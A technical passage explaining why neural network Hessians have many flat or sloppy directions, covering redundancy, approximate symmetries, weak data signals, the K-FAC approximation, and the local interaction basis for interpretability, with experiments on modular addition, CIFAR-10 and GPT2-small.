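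Suppose a layer of three units, with activations a₁, a₂ and a₃, feeds a layer of four through 12 weights, and a₃ = a₁ + a₂ on every input. If we raise a receiving unit's weights from a₁ and a₂ by t and lower its weight from a₃ by t, its total input stays the same however large t is. We can do this separately for each of the four receiving units, so this one dependence gives four free directions, each with a zero eigenvalue. In general, each linear dependence among a layer's activations gives one zero eigenvalue for each unit in the next layer.

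Dependent gradients work in much the same way. Suppose g₃ = g₄ on every input, so the third and fourth receiving units always have the same influence on the output. Raising a weight into one of them and lowering the matching weight into the other by the same amount then has no effect to first order. Each of the three sending units allows one such change, which gives three zero eigenvalues. In general, the number equals the width of the sending layer. One direction is in both sets, so the two dependences together give 4 + 3 − 1 = 6 zero eigenvalues among the 12.

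Moving along these directions can still change the network's behaviour, because the gradients can change as the weights move. For example, the network f(x) = (wx)² has zero gradient with respect to w at w = 0 on every input, so the behavioural loss has zero curvature there, but it still grows as w⁴.

Bushnaq and colleagues also argue that when the step from one layer to the next does not depend on some combination of activations, every earlier layer must have linearly dependent gradients. This holds if the layers in between are linear, but rectified linear units (ReLUs) can prevent it. For example, the output max(p₁, 0) − max(p₂, 0) does not change when both activations change by the same amount. Its gradient with respect to (p₁, p₂) is (1, 0) on inputs where only the first unit is active and (0, −1) where only the second is. These gradients are linearly independent, so the redundancy in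 the activations does not carry back to p₁ and p₂.

#### Units that fire together

Two ReLUs that fire on exactly the same inputs create further free directions. Bushnaq and colleagues call such units synchronised. Let their total inputs be p₁ and p₂, and their outgoing weights to some later unit be w₁ and w₂. Together they contribute w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ to that unit when they are on and nothing when they are off.

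We can add t times the second unit's incoming weights to the first unit's, so that p₁ becomes p₁ + tp₂. If we also lower w₂ by tw₁, the contribution becomes

w₁(p₁ + tp₂) + (w₂ − tw₁)p₂ = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂,

which is what it was before. The new mixture has to be positive on the same inputs as the old p₁. This is true for any positive t and, on a finite dataset, for small enough negative t as well. Swapping the roles of the two units gives a second free direction.

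A group of m synchronised units has m² free directions, of which m are the usual rescalings of single units. A layer of three ReLUs has three free directions if no two units are synchronised, 2² + 1² = 5 if two are, and nine if all three are. These counts assume that the units' total inputs are linearly independent. If one unit's total input is always twice another's, for example, some of these directions are already counted under dependent activations.

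Similarly, if two attention heads with 64 internal dimensions attend to the same positions on all the data, together they have 8,192 free directions on top of the 4,096 that each head has anyway.

#### What we can drop

Exact dependences between activations are rare in real networks, but near-dependences have a similar effect. If some combination of activations typically has size 0.01 instead of 1, we can change the weights along that combination by a hundred times as much and change the next layer by the same amount. The curvature in that direction is then 10,000 times smaller, so the direction is sloppy but not completely flat.

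We can use free directions to simplify a network. In the example with a₃ = a₁ + a₂, we could add each weight from a₃ to the matching weights from a₁ and a₂, then disconnect the third unit without changing any output on the data. As with Optimal Brain Surgeon, this works only because we adjust other weights to compensate, so it doesn't mean the third unit was idle in the original network.

The redundancy may also hold only on the training data. If a pixel is black in every training image, its weights can change without affecting the output on those images, but they will affect the output on an image in which that pixel is lit. Bushnaq and colleagues note that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, reduces this problem because it pushes weights with no effect on the training data towards zero.

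### Symmetries that almost hold

The redundancies described so far depend on the data and the trained weights, but others come from the architecture. A ReLU network has relatively few exact continuous symmetries, mainly the rescalings. A linear network has many more, because we can insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between two layers. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, propose that most near-zero eigenvalues of a ReLU network are the zero eigenvalues that a linear network would have, raised slightly.

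Their simplest example has 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and three outputs, with 400 + 60 = 460 weights. If the hidden units are linear, the output depends only on the product of the two weight matrices, which has 60 entries. The Hessian at a minimum of the loss therefore has 60 nonzero eigenvalues and 400 zero eigenvalues.

Kühn and Rosenow then introduce the nonlinearity gradually. Each hidden unit leaves positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 1 − ε, so it is linear at ε = 0 and an ordinary ReLU at ε = 1. The targets come from a network with the same weights, so the fit is perfect and the Hessian equals the Fisher matrix. As ε grows, 20 eigenvalues stay at zero because they correspond to the rescalings. Nearly all of the other 380 rise in proportion to ε².

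We can see where the square comes from by writing the unit's response to an input z as

(1 − ε/2)z + (ε/2)|z|.

A small step along one of the linear network's free directions leaves the linear part of the output unchanged to first order. Only the absolute-value part changes, in proportion to ε, so the curvature along that direction is proportional to ε². At ε = 1, the low-curvature eigenvectors still lie almost entirely in the space of these free directions. The stiff eigenvectors lie mostly outside that space, except for three extra outliers, which appear because ReLU activations are positive on average.

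These eigenvalues are still small at ε = 1, where the linear and absolute-value parts have equal weight, and the ε² rule does not explain this. A likely reason is that the absolute-value part's curvature is spread over many directions. Replacing z by |z| changes only the signs of gradient entries, so the two parts contribute equally to the sum of the eigenvalues. The linear part concentrates its share in 60 directions, while the absolute-value part can spread its share over as many as 440.

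#### A network trained on photographs

Kühn and Rosenow also trained a ReLU network on CIFAR-10, with 3,072 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 units each and 410,880 weights. They rescaled the images so that the 100 directions with the most pixel variation had equal variance and the rest had much less. For comparison, they copied the trained weights into a network with linear hidden units.

The linear network should have 900 stiff directions, one for each pairing of 100 input directions with nine outputs. There are nine independent outputs for the ten classes because adding the same number to all ten raw scores doesn't change the probabilities. Of the other 409,980 directions, 383,232 don't change the network's predictions on any input, and 26,748 change them only through the input directions with suppressed variance.

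The ReLU network's spectrum matched this prediction closely. Apart from nine outliers, its 900 stiffest eigenvectors lay almost entirely outside the linear network's flat space, and later ones lay almost entirely inside it. Computing all the eigenvectors was impractical, but the top 5,000 covered 95% of the 900-dimensional stiff space, so the remaining 400,000 or so must lie almost entirely in the flat space. The change at 900 was sharp partly because of how Kühn and Rosenow prepared the images. With the original pixel variances, it was gradual.

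This is good evidence about where the small eigenvalues come from, but the directions can still matter. A step along one of them can change what the ReLU network computes while leaving the linear comparison unchanged. For example, max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0) equals |x|. If we multiply both outgoing weights by 1 + t, the output becomes (1 + t)|x|. With linear units, the same network would output x − x = 0 before and after the change, so this direction would count as flat in the linear comparison even though it scales every output of the ReLU network. Hidden layers are useful because they can compute functions that a single matrix cannot, and an analysis that discards these directions could miss those functions.

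#### Symmetries of the network and data together

Arjevani finds that the exact symmetries of ReLU networks generally account for a vanishing share of the zero eigenvalues. One example is a network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of ten units each, and 231 parameters, which learns to compute the sum of max(xᵢ, 0) over its inputs. At one family of perfect solutions, at least 120 eigenvalues are zero, but rescaling symmetries account for only 20 of them.

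The other 100 arise because the second hidden layer's inputs are never negative at these solutions, so its units act linearly. The last two layers have 121 parameters but together compute only ten weights and a bias, so 110 directions are redundant. Adding the ten rescalings of the first hidden layer gives 120. This is again the redundancy of synchronised units. We could not have predicted it from the architecture alone, because with other weights the same units would switch on and off.

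This result is compatible with Kühn and Rosenow's, because they count symmetries that the ReLU network has only approximately. Arjevani also compares networks with a nearby, more symmetric case, but considers the data as well as the architecture. Suppose the data form 15 clusters, one per class, whose centres are equally far from the origin and at right angles to each other. Swapping two classes then gives an equivalent problem. Combined with matching symmetries of the network, this forces many of the Hessian's eigenvalues to be equal. Arjevani's network has 1,800 weights, but only 29 eigenvalues stay well away from zero. If the centres are random, the symmetry is only approximate, and eigenvalues that were equal spread out into clusters. One group of 14 equal eigenvalues becomes 14 separate outliers, which helps explain why the number of outliers tends to follow the number of classes.

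### Tasks and penalties that break symmetries

Breaking a symmetry can also make a direction stiff. Ersoy, Ladewig and Wiesner (2026), in *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks*, study freedoms that remain only until the task asks for something more. Their smallest model is

f(x) = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂.

If the task specifies only the first product, a₁b₁, then three of the four parameter directions are flat at a solution. One makes offsetting changes to a₁ and b₁, and the other two change a₂ and b₂, which don't affect the loss. If the task also requires a₂b₂ = 0.8, one of these directions becomes stiff and two stay flat. At an exact solution, each new requirement adds uuᵀ to the Hessian, where u is the gradient of the newly required quantity, so each independent requirement adds one nonzero eigenvalue. The Fisher matrix gains one too, so the model's predictions change along the new stiff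 direction.

On this account, a direction can be flat because performance on the task does not depend on the quantity the direction controls. We can then reasonably ignore the direction when explaining performance on that task, but it could be stiff for a different task.

Weight decay complicates matters because it adds curvature of its own. Suppose we add a penalty of (β/2)(a₂² + b₂²) to the loss for the second product. When β is less than 0.8, the minimum is at a₂ = b₂ = √(0.8 − β). The Hessian of the penalised loss then has two eigenvalues:

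- 2(0.8 − β) along the direction that changes the product
- 2β along the direction that trades a₂ against b₂ and leaves the product unchanged to first order

At β = 0.5, these are 0.6 and 1.0. The redundant direction is now stiffer than the one that changes the output, so ranking directions by this Hessian would put them in the wrong order. The Fisher matrix gives 0.6 and zero, which is the right order.

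A stronger penalty can stop the model from learning the second product at all. At β = 1, the minimum is at a₂ = b₂ = 0, where the Hessian's eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2 but the Fisher matrix is zero in both directions. To find out what the network currently computes, we should therefore use the Fisher matrix or the behavioural loss, not the Hessian of a penalised training loss. Ersoy and colleagues derive this for linear and deep linear networks, so it is less clear how fully the two kinds of curvature separate in nonlinear ones.

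### Weak signals in the data

A parameter direction can also be nearly flat because it changes how the network responds to a feature that hardly varies across the inputs. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025) connects this to a regularity in how networks train.

Earlier experiments followed many networks as they trained on CIFAR-10. The networks had between 0.6 million and 50 million weights and differed in architecture, training algorithm and regularisation. At each stage, the experimenters recorded the probabilities a network gave to every class for every image. These probabilities define a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions, since there are 50,000 images and nine independent probabilities for each.

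The paths of all these networks stayed close to the same small set of dimensions. Two dimensions preserved about 71% of the structure of the distances between predictions, and 50 preserved 98%. These percentages don't measure accuracy, so a network restricted to two dimensions wouldn't necessarily be 71% as accurate.

#### Why training stays in a few dimensions

Linear models trained on the same images followed similar paths, and Mao and colleagues use them to explain the pattern. In linear regression trained by gradient descent, the vector r of errors on the training examples changes at each step according to

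rₜ₊₁ = (I − αK)rₜ,

where α is the step size and K is the input correlation matrix. Each entry of K is the dot product of two inputs, divided by the number of examples. Along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue κ, each step multiplies the error by 1 − ακ. The error therefore shrinks quickly where the inputs vary a lot and slowly where they vary little. With a step size of 0.5, the share of the initial error that training removes is:

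| Eigenvalue of K | After 20 steps | After 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 1% | 63% |

After 20 steps, the predictions have moved mainly along the first two directions. Mao and colleagues show that three things control how many dimensions the paths occupy:

- **The decay of the input correlations.** If the eigenvalues of K fall off quickly, the first few dimensions capture most of the movement.
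- **The scale of the initial weights.** If the initial weights are small compared with the true ones, different runs start from nearly the same predictions and follow similar paths. Larger initial weights scatter the starting points and add dimensions.
- **The length of training.** More steps give the slower directions time to move.

Real data often have the required decay. Mao and colleagues found that the correlation eigenvalues of CIFAR-10 pixels, bird recordings and a language model's representations of text are all spread nearly evenly on a logarithmic scale over a wide range. They call such data sloppy.

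Biochemical models, by contrast, are sloppy because their equations limit the curves they can produce, so their possible predictions form a narrow hyper-ribbon. Deep networks have no comparable limit, since a large enough one can fit even random labels. Mao and colleagues therefore argue that the low dimension comes from the task rather than the model. This fits with Bialek's report that a deep network trained on random labels does not have a sloppy spectrum.

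The proof covers only linear models and the related kernel machines, so the evidence for deep networks is that their paths look similar to those of the linear models. The similarity is imperfect. All the nonlinear networks in the experiment fitted the training images perfectly, but the linear ones did not. A map built from the linear models' predictions also represents the nonlinear networks less faithfully than a map built from all of them.

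#### A weak signal can still be decisive

In a linear model, weak signals correspond exactly to flat directions. If the loss is half the mean squared error, the Hessian is the average of xxᵀ over the inputs x, and its nonzero eigenvalues equal those of K. A direction in which the inputs vary little is therefore a sloppy direction for the weights.

A model may rely on a weight even if the loss is nearly flat in that weight's direction. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent inputs with mean zero, x₁ has variance 1, x₂ has variance 0.0001, and the target is x₁ + 100x₂. The fitted weights are 1 and 100, with curvatures 1 and 0.0001. By the saliency formula ½hθ², where h is the curvature and θ is the weight, deleting either weight raises the loss by 0.5.

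The answer also depends on how long we train. If the second weight starts at zero and the step size is 0.5, it reaches about 4.9 after 1,000 steps. If we then set it back to zero, half the mean squared change in the outputs is about 0.0012. If we instead do this at the end of training, half the mean squared change is 0.5. The curvature is 0.0001 throughout, because the Hessian of a linear model does not depend on its weights. So the same small eigenvalue can belong to a signal that the model has barely begun to use or to one that it fully relies on.

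### Telling flat directions apart

How flat a direction appears depends partly on how we measure curvature. A symmetry guarantees a zero eigenvalue of the Hessian only where the gradient is zero. Kühn and Rosenow illustrate this with the loss (x² + y² − 1)², which is unchanged by rotation about the origin. The curvature in the y direction is zero at the minimum (1, 0), but 12 at (2, 0), because a straight step in that direction leaves the circle of equal loss and increases the loss. The Fisher matrix avoids this problem when the symmetry leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

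Arjevani describes the opposite error, in which software computes zero curvature where the expected loss is curved. The function max(X − w, 0) has zero second derivative in w everywhere except at its kink, so automatic differentiation gives zero for every sample of X. But if X has a standard normal distribution, the function's average over X is smooth in w, with a second derivative of about 0.4 at w = 0. Averaging the samples' second derivatives misses this curvature because it all comes from the kinks. In networks, the error affects the residual part of the Hessian but not the Fisher matrix, which uses only first derivatives.

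Once we have measured the curvature properly, a few experiments can help us find out why a direction is flat:

| Cause | What we would observe | What we can drop |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Curvature appears when we add data | Nothing yet |
| Exact redundancy or symmetry | Outputs on the data stay the same over a long, possibly curved path | The position along that path |
| Approximate symmetry | Outputs stay the same if we make the units linear, but not in the real network | Only what our error tolerance allows |
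| Weak input signal | Curvature rises when we rescale the inputs to equal variance | The weights, if deleting them barely changes the outputs |

When a direction is flat because parameters are exactly redundant, its flatness alone is enough reason to ignore it. Even then, we can ignore only how the computation is divided among the parameters, and only for inputs like those in the data. When a direction is flat for any other reason, we need evidence beyond the eigenvalue before ignoring it.

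These tests are harder to apply to individual Hessian eigenvectors, because eigenvectors with similar small eigenvalues can mix directions that are flat for different reasons. In Kühn and Rosenow's network, the effects of symmetry and low pixel variance were mixed when the images kept their original variances. For redundancy within a layer, we can look at two much smaller matrices instead. The activation Gram matrix A is the average over the data of aaᵀ, where a is the layer's activation vector, and the gradient Gram matrix B is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the backpropagated gradient. A zero eigenvalue of A means that the activations are linearly dependent, and a zero eigenvalue of B means the same for the gradients.

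## Bases built from gradients and interactions

The matrices A and B reveal redundancy in a layer, and together they approximate the layer's whole Hessian. We can also use them to choose directions for the layer's activations. Activation directions are easier to interpret than parameter directions, because we can look up which inputs produce a large value along each one.

### From a layer's Hessian to K-FAC

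Take the weights W that connect one layer's activations to the total inputs of the next layer's units. The derivative of an output with respect to the weight Wᵢⱼ is gᵢaⱼ, as we saw. The Hessian of the behavioural loss multiplies pairs of these derivatives, so its entry for the weights Wᵢⱼ and Wᵢ′ⱼ′ is

2 × average over inputs of (aⱼaⱼ′)(Σ gᵢgᵢ′),

where the sum runs over the network's outputs. Each entry is an average of activation products times gradient products. Bushnaq and colleagues simplify it with two assumptions of independence:

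1. Within a layer, the activation products are unrelated to the gradient products, so we can average the two separately.
2. Different layers are independent enough that each eigenvector of the Hessian involves the weights of only one layer.

The first assumption turns the entry into 2Aⱼⱼ′Bᵢᵢ′, where B is the average of the gradient products. For all the layer's weights at once, this is

H ≈ 2 B ⊗ A.

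The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of B with that entry times the whole matrix A. The order of the factors depends on whether we list the weights by row or by column. The second assumption sets every Hessian entry that links weights in different layers to zero.

*Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced this approximation, called K-FAC, to speed up training. The paper applied it to the Fisher matrix, so its gradients are of log-probabilities instead of outputs. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) explains that the same method can approximate the Gauss-Newton matrix or the empirical Fisher, depending on which gradients go into B. The earlier warning about the empirical Fisher therefore applies to K-FAC too.

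A layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has about 2.4 million weights, so its block of the Hessian has about 5.6 trillion entries. A and B together have only about ten million.

The factors also give the eigenvectors directly. If v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue α, and u is an eigenvector of B with eigenvalue β, then the weight direction uvᵀ has curvature 2αβ. Changing the weights in this direction makes the next layer respond along u whenever the activations vary along v. The direction is stiff if the activations vary a lot along v and the output is sensitive to changes along u.

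In the earlier example, 12 weights connect three sending units to four receiving ones. One linear dependence among the activations leaves A with two nonzero eigenvalues, and one among the gradients leaves B with three. K-FAC therefore gives 2 × 3 = 6 nonzero curvatures and six zeros, the same count as before.

### Where the two assumptions fail

Martens and Grosse call the first assumption a major approximation that probably never becomes exact under realistic conditions. They tested it on a small network with four hidden layers of 20 units, trained to classify shrunken images of handwritten digits. They compared the exact Fisher matrix with the approximation for the middle layers and judged that the approximation captured the "coarse structure".

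*Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2023) notes that the approximation is exact within each layer of a deep linear network with squared error. In such a network, the gradients of the outputs are the same for every input, so they cannot be correlated with the incoming activations. In a network of rectified linear units, some correlation is hard to avoid, because the incoming activations determine which units are on and a unit that is off has zero gradient.

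Suppose a weight's incoming activation a and output gradient g both equal 1 on the same 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. The true curvature, the average of a²g², is 0.01, but K-FAC multiplies the average of a² by the average of g² and gets 0.0001. If a second weight has the same averages but its a and g are nonzero on different inputs, its true curvature is zero and K-FAC still gives 0.0001. K-FAC therefore gives both weights the same curvature, although only the first affects the output.

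K-FAC assumes that products of activations are independent of products of gradients. This is not much weaker than assuming that individual activations and gradients are independent, because the matrix aaᵀ determines the activation vector a up to its sign. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) nevertheless defends the assumption as much weaker. The formula also holds under a weaker condition, that the two kinds of product are uncorrelated. *Learning Expressive Priors for Generalization and Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks* (2023) reports that independence usually fails in practice. It describes another method that searches for the best-fitting pair of factors and usually comes closer to the Fisher matrix than K-FAC does. So part of K-FAC's error comes from using plain averages as the factors, not from the Kronecker form itself.

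The second assumption fails in the network f(x) = abx, where each weight is a layer. At a = b = 1, the Hessian's eigenvalues are 2 and 0, but dropping the entries that link the layers makes both 1. The approximation halves the curvature of the stiff direction and assigns curvature to the free direction, which has none.

Martens and Grosse found that the inverse of the Fisher matrix was roughly block-diagonal, with small entries between layers, but the Fisher matrix itself was not. This suits their training method, which needs the inverse. It is less reassuring for ranking directions, because stiff directions have the smallest eigenvalues in the inverse. An approximation can therefore match the inverse well overall and still get the stiff directions wrong.

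### From weights to activations

Bushnaq and colleagues want a basis for a layer's activations that leaves out directions with no effect. Some of these are eigenvectors of A with eigenvalue zero, along which the activations never vary. The activations do vary along the others, but the weights pass that variation on only in combinations that don't affect the output.

To find the second kind, we carry the gradients back one more step. If g is the gradient at the receiving units, the gradient at the activations is Wᵀg, so the gradient Gram matrix there is WᵀBW. From here on, B means this matrix, which is taken at the same place as A.

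The eigenvectors of A and B usually point in different directions, so rotating the activations cannot make both matrices diagonal. We therefore whiten the activations first, rotating and rescaling them until A is the identity matrix. Further rotation leaves the identity unchanged, so we can then rotate them again to make B diagonal, which gives the interaction basis.

#### A two-feature example

Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated activations, f₁ and f₂, with mean zero and variances of 4 and 1, so A = diag(4, 1). Suppose also that the network has one output, whose gradient with respect to (f₁, f₂) is (1, 1) on every input.

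Principal component analysis, the standard way to find the directions in which data vary most, uses only A. It ranks f₁ first and f₂ second, and keeps both.

For the interaction basis, we whiten by dividing f₁ by its standard deviation of 2. A step of one unit in the whitened coordinate f₁/2 changes f₁ by 2, so the gradient becomes (2, 1). The whitened version of B is the outer product of this vector with itself:

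| | f₁/2 | f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| f₁/2 | 4 | 2 |
| f₂ | 2 | 1 |

The trace is 5 and the determinant is 4 × 1 − 2 × 2 = 0, so the eigenvalues are 5 and 0. The eigenvector for 5 is (2, 1)/√5, which gives the feature (2 × f₁/2 + f₂)/√5 = (f₁ + f₂)/√5. Multiplying by the square root of the eigenvalue gives f₁ + f₂, which is the only surviving feature and exactly the combination the output depends on. The discarded feature is proportional to f₁ − 4f₂, which is uncorrelated with f₁ + f₂ over the data.

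#### What the eigenvalue measures

The eigenvalue of 5 is also the variance of f₁ + f₂. Replacing this feature with its average would change the output by a mean squared distance of 5. The eigenvalue therefore predicts the effect of an ablation in a linear network, and approximately predicts it in a nonlinear one. It combines how sensitive the output is to the feature with how much the feature varies, much as saliency combines a weight's curvature with its distance from zero. This partly repairs premise 3, that sensitivity predicts the effect of removal.

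Whitening also helps with premise 2, about units of distance. If we double f₁ and halve the weights that read it, its variance rises from 4 to 16 and its gradient falls from 1 to ½, but the whitened gradient is still √16 × ½ = 2. Bushnaq and colleagues show that the same holds for any invertible linear change of the layer's coordinates, provided the weights change to compensate. The features stay the same apart from their signs, except that directions with equal eigenvalues can rotate among themselves.

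Whitening therefore measures distance in standard deviations of the data. This is more natural than using the Euclidean distance between weight vectors, but the result depends on which data we use.

### The local interaction basis

The original interaction basis uses gradients of the network's final output. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, developed a version that uses gradients of the next layer's features instead. It works backwards from the output:

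1. In every layer to be analysed, subtract the mean from each activation and find the principal components. These are the eigenvectors of A, which is now the covariance matrix of the activations.
2. In the final layer, rotate the activations to their principal components without rescaling them. These are the final layer's features.
3. Go back one layer. Rotate its activations to their principal components, drop those with near-zero variance, and divide each of the others by its standard deviation.
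4. For every input, compute the Jacobian of the next layer's features with respect to these whitened activations. Stack all the Jacobians into one tall matrix, with a row for each next-layer feature on each input and a column for each whitened activation.
5. Find the right singular vectors of the tall matrix, which are the eigenvectors of B. They are perpendicular directions, ranked by how strongly they affect the next layer's features.
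6. Drop the directions with near-zero singular values. Rotate the activations to the remaining ones and multiply each by its singular value (scaled for the number of inputs), so that features with more effect are larger.
7. Repeat from step 3 until the first layer.

The rotation in step 5 is also meant to make the interactions sparse, so that each feature affects only a few features in the next layer. Bushnaq and colleagues prove that, in a network without nonlinearities, each feature then feeds exactly one feature in the next layer, and every layer's features are the principal components of the output. For a nonlinear network, they offer the rotation as a good guess and have no proof that it gives the sparsest interactions.

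#### Local and global versions

Each step of the algorithm looks only one layer ahead, but because the steps run backwards from the output, they carry information about what affects the output to earlier layers. Suppose a feature raises h₁ and h₂ in the next layer by the same amount, and the output depends only on h₁ − h₂. When the algorithm reaches the feature's layer, it has already dropped the part of h₁ and h₂ that does not affect the output. The feature does not change the remaining part, h₁ − h₂, so the algorithm drops the feature too.

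The two versions can still give different results. Suppose the output depends on h₁ for half the inputs, and a feature in the earlier layer affects h₁ only on the other half. The global version multiplies the two effects input by input, gets zero every time and drops the feature. The local version keeps it because each effect is nonzero on some inputs.

In practice the global and local versions differed little. On one modular addition network, the global version needed 131 interactions across the attention layer and 82 across the MLP to preserve accuracy, and the local version needed 133 and 82. Bushnaq and colleagues chose the local version because it takes less compute.

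The method still takes a lot of computation for transformers, where a feature at one position in the text can affect features at many later positions. To reduce the computation, it takes the gradient of a random combination of positions, each with a coefficient of +1 or −1, instead of a separate gradient for each position. The squared result is correct on average because the cross terms between positions cancel. Even so, GPT2-small, a language model with 85 million parameters, took about 24 hours of GPU time for only 500 sequences of text.

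### A graph of interactions

Once every layer has its features, we can draw the network as a graph, with a node for each feature and an edge between each pair of features in adjacent layers. Bushnaq and colleagues measure the strength of an edge with integrated gradients, a method that divides a function's value among its inputs. To find how much feature j contributes to feature i in the next layer on a given input, they scale all the activations in the earlier layer from zero up to their actual values. They average the derivative of feature i with respect to feature j along the way, then multiply this average by the value of feature j.

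For example, suppose feature i is the product of two earlier features with values 2 and 3. When both are at a fraction s of their full values, the derivative with respect to the first is 3s, which averages 1.5 as s goes from 0 to 1. The first feature therefore contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3. The second also contributes 3, and together they account for the full value of 6. If we used only the derivative at the end point, each would contribute 6, for a total of 12, which is twice the actual value.

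The strength of the edge is the root mean square of these contributions over the data. A plain average would let positive and negative contributions cancel.

#### Removing edges

To test how sparse the interactions are, Bushnaq and colleagues remove edges and see how well the network still works. Removing the edge from feature j to feature i takes two runs of the layer. In the first, they set feature j to zero and save only the value of feature i. In the second, they leave feature j unchanged and save the value of every feature except i. They then combine the saved values and send them through the rest of the network. This removes feature j's effect on feature i without changing its effect on the layer's other outputs.

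They remove the weakest edges first and search for the smallest number that preserves the network's performance to within a set tolerance. This number depends on how well the edges are ranked, because if an edge ranked as weak is essential, the search has to keep it and every edge ranked above it. Removing only some of the edges can also produce combinations of activations that the later layers did not receive in training.

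#### Searching for modules

A circuit that works mostly on its own should appear in the graph as a module, a group of features with many strong edges inside it and few leading out. Bushnaq and colleagues look for modules with the Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding such groups in networks. It groups nodes so that the edges inside each group have more total weight than we would expect from how well connected the nodes are.

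The algorithm receives each edge's weight as log(E/ε) rather than its raw strength E, where ε is the strength of the weakest edge needed to maintain accuracy. With ε = 0.01, an edge of strength 1 has a weight of 4.6 and an edge of strength 0.1 has a weight of 2.3, so two of the weaker edges connect a pair of modules as firmly as one edge that is ten times stronger.

The logarithm comes from earlier theoretical work in which Bushnaq and colleagues argue that modular networks should have more free directions. If two modules don't interact, moving along a free direction in one can't interfere with a free direction in the other. Each connection between them adds a risk of interference that grows roughly with the logarithm of the connection's strength. The argument covers only changes to parameters inside the modules, so it does not prove that networks with many free directions are usually modular.

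### Tests against principal components

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the local interaction basis with principal components in four kinds of network. They chose principal components as a minimal baseline because the local interaction basis starts from them and adds information about what later layers use.

#### Modular addition

They trained five one-layer transformers on this task modulo 113, each from a different random seed, and all five reached 100% accuracy. Such networks tend to represent the numbers as waves of a few frequencies, so we know roughly what the features should look like.

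The two bases differed most clearly in how many irrelevant features they included. In the middle layer, between attention and the MLP, the researchers inspected the first 25 features of each network and counted those with incoming edges but no outgoing ones. Across the five seeds, they found about 14 such features among the principal components and three in the local interaction basis. These features probably carry information that the network has computed but no longer uses. The count is rough because it was made by eye. It also tests the property the method was designed to have, so it shows that the method works as intended on this task but not that its features are easier to understand.

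The difference was larger in the last layer before the output, but the authors consider this somewhat trivial because a fixed matrix follows that layer, and running principal component analysis after the matrix would avoid the problem.

To test interpretability, they counted the features whose variance came more than 90% from a single frequency, among the top ten in each layer:

| Seed | Local interaction basis | Principal components |
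|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 13 | 5 |

The local interaction basis leads 74 to 68 in total, but only because of the last seed. Without that seed, principal components lead 63 to 61. The paper concludes that neither basis has a consistent advantage.

The results for sparsity were also mixed. Across the attention layer, the local interaction basis needed fewer edges to keep accuracy above 99.9% in all five networks. Across the MLP, it needed fewer in three networks and more in the other two. The module search separated the frequencies well in one network, but the authors say they picked that network for its simplicity and adjusted the search settings for it. The search did not reliably separate the frequencies in the other networks.

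#### Photographs

The results were better for small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, with two hidden layers of 60 units each. These classifiers were only about 47% accurate, compared with 41% for a linear classifier on the pixels. In every layer and for all five seeds, the local interaction basis needed fewer edges than principal components did to stay within 0.1 percentage points of the original accuracy. About 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough, while the two hidden layers can have up to 3,600 edges between them.

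One chain of strong edges ran through the whole network, and its features distinguished animals from vehicles. The full network separated the two with an AUROC of 0.946, and the single direction in its final layer reached 0.932. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen vehicle scores higher than a randomly chosen animal, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Principal components spread the same distinction over several directions.

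The label "animal" or "vehicle" explained only 54% of the variance along this direction. The rest might have been noise or served some other purpose. In a test of these two possibilities, replacing each image's value along the direction with the average for its true group raised the classifier's accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%.

The replacement gives the network part of the answer, so some improvement was inevitable. The network chose the right group 88.2% of the time, so given the right group it chose the right class about 47.6/88.2 = 54% of the time. A network that always chose the right group and was otherwise no better would therefore be about 54% accurate, which is close to the accuracy measured after the replacement. So this one direction seems to carry nearly all of the network's distinction between animals and vehicles, and the variance the replacement erased seems to have been mostly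 noise. This is the study's best evidence that the method can isolate something a network uses.

#### Language models

The method worked much less well on GPT2-small and on TinyStories-1M, a model with a million parameters trained on children's stories. In GPT2-small, the first four directions varied with position in the text. The first marked whether a token was at the start, the second grew steadily along the text, and the third and fourth rose and fell in waves. Position explained about 97% of the variance in these four directions. But the principal components showed very similar features, so the extra rotation had not helped.

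The other directions were mostly hard to interpret. One responded most strongly to the first token of surnames and brand names, but also to tokens that did not fit this pattern. Another had its highest values mainly on the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but this did not explain which inputs gave it intermediate values. An interpretation based only on the most extreme examples would have been wrong for most of this direction's range.

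The graph made sense where we would expect it to. For example, the position features had strong edges to most of the features that attention produced. The other edges across the attention and MLP layers were dense and hard to interpret, and the graph showed no evidence of modules.

In GPT2-small, the researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the edges in either basis before the loss rose by 0.1, which they considered a fairly large increase. The local interaction basis allowed slightly more removals in some early attention layers and most MLP layers, but the results were noisy. In TinyStories-1M, where it was practical to use more data, the local interaction basis was sparser in every attention and MLP layer. This could mean that GPT2-small needed more data too. The researchers didn't test this, because they thought that even an improvement from 80% to 90% would not make the network understandable.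 Two layers with 768 features each have about 590,000 possible edges between them, so removing 90% would still leave 59,000.

### When features outnumber dimensions

Any basis for a layer has at most as many directions as the layer has dimensions. If a network represents more features than that, which researchers call superposition, no basis can give each feature its own direction. Superposition can work if only a few features are active at a time, because they then rarely interfere with one another. Bushnaq and colleagues speculate that superposition explains their result. They had assumed that features do not outnumber dimensions, which they think is probably wrong for language models.

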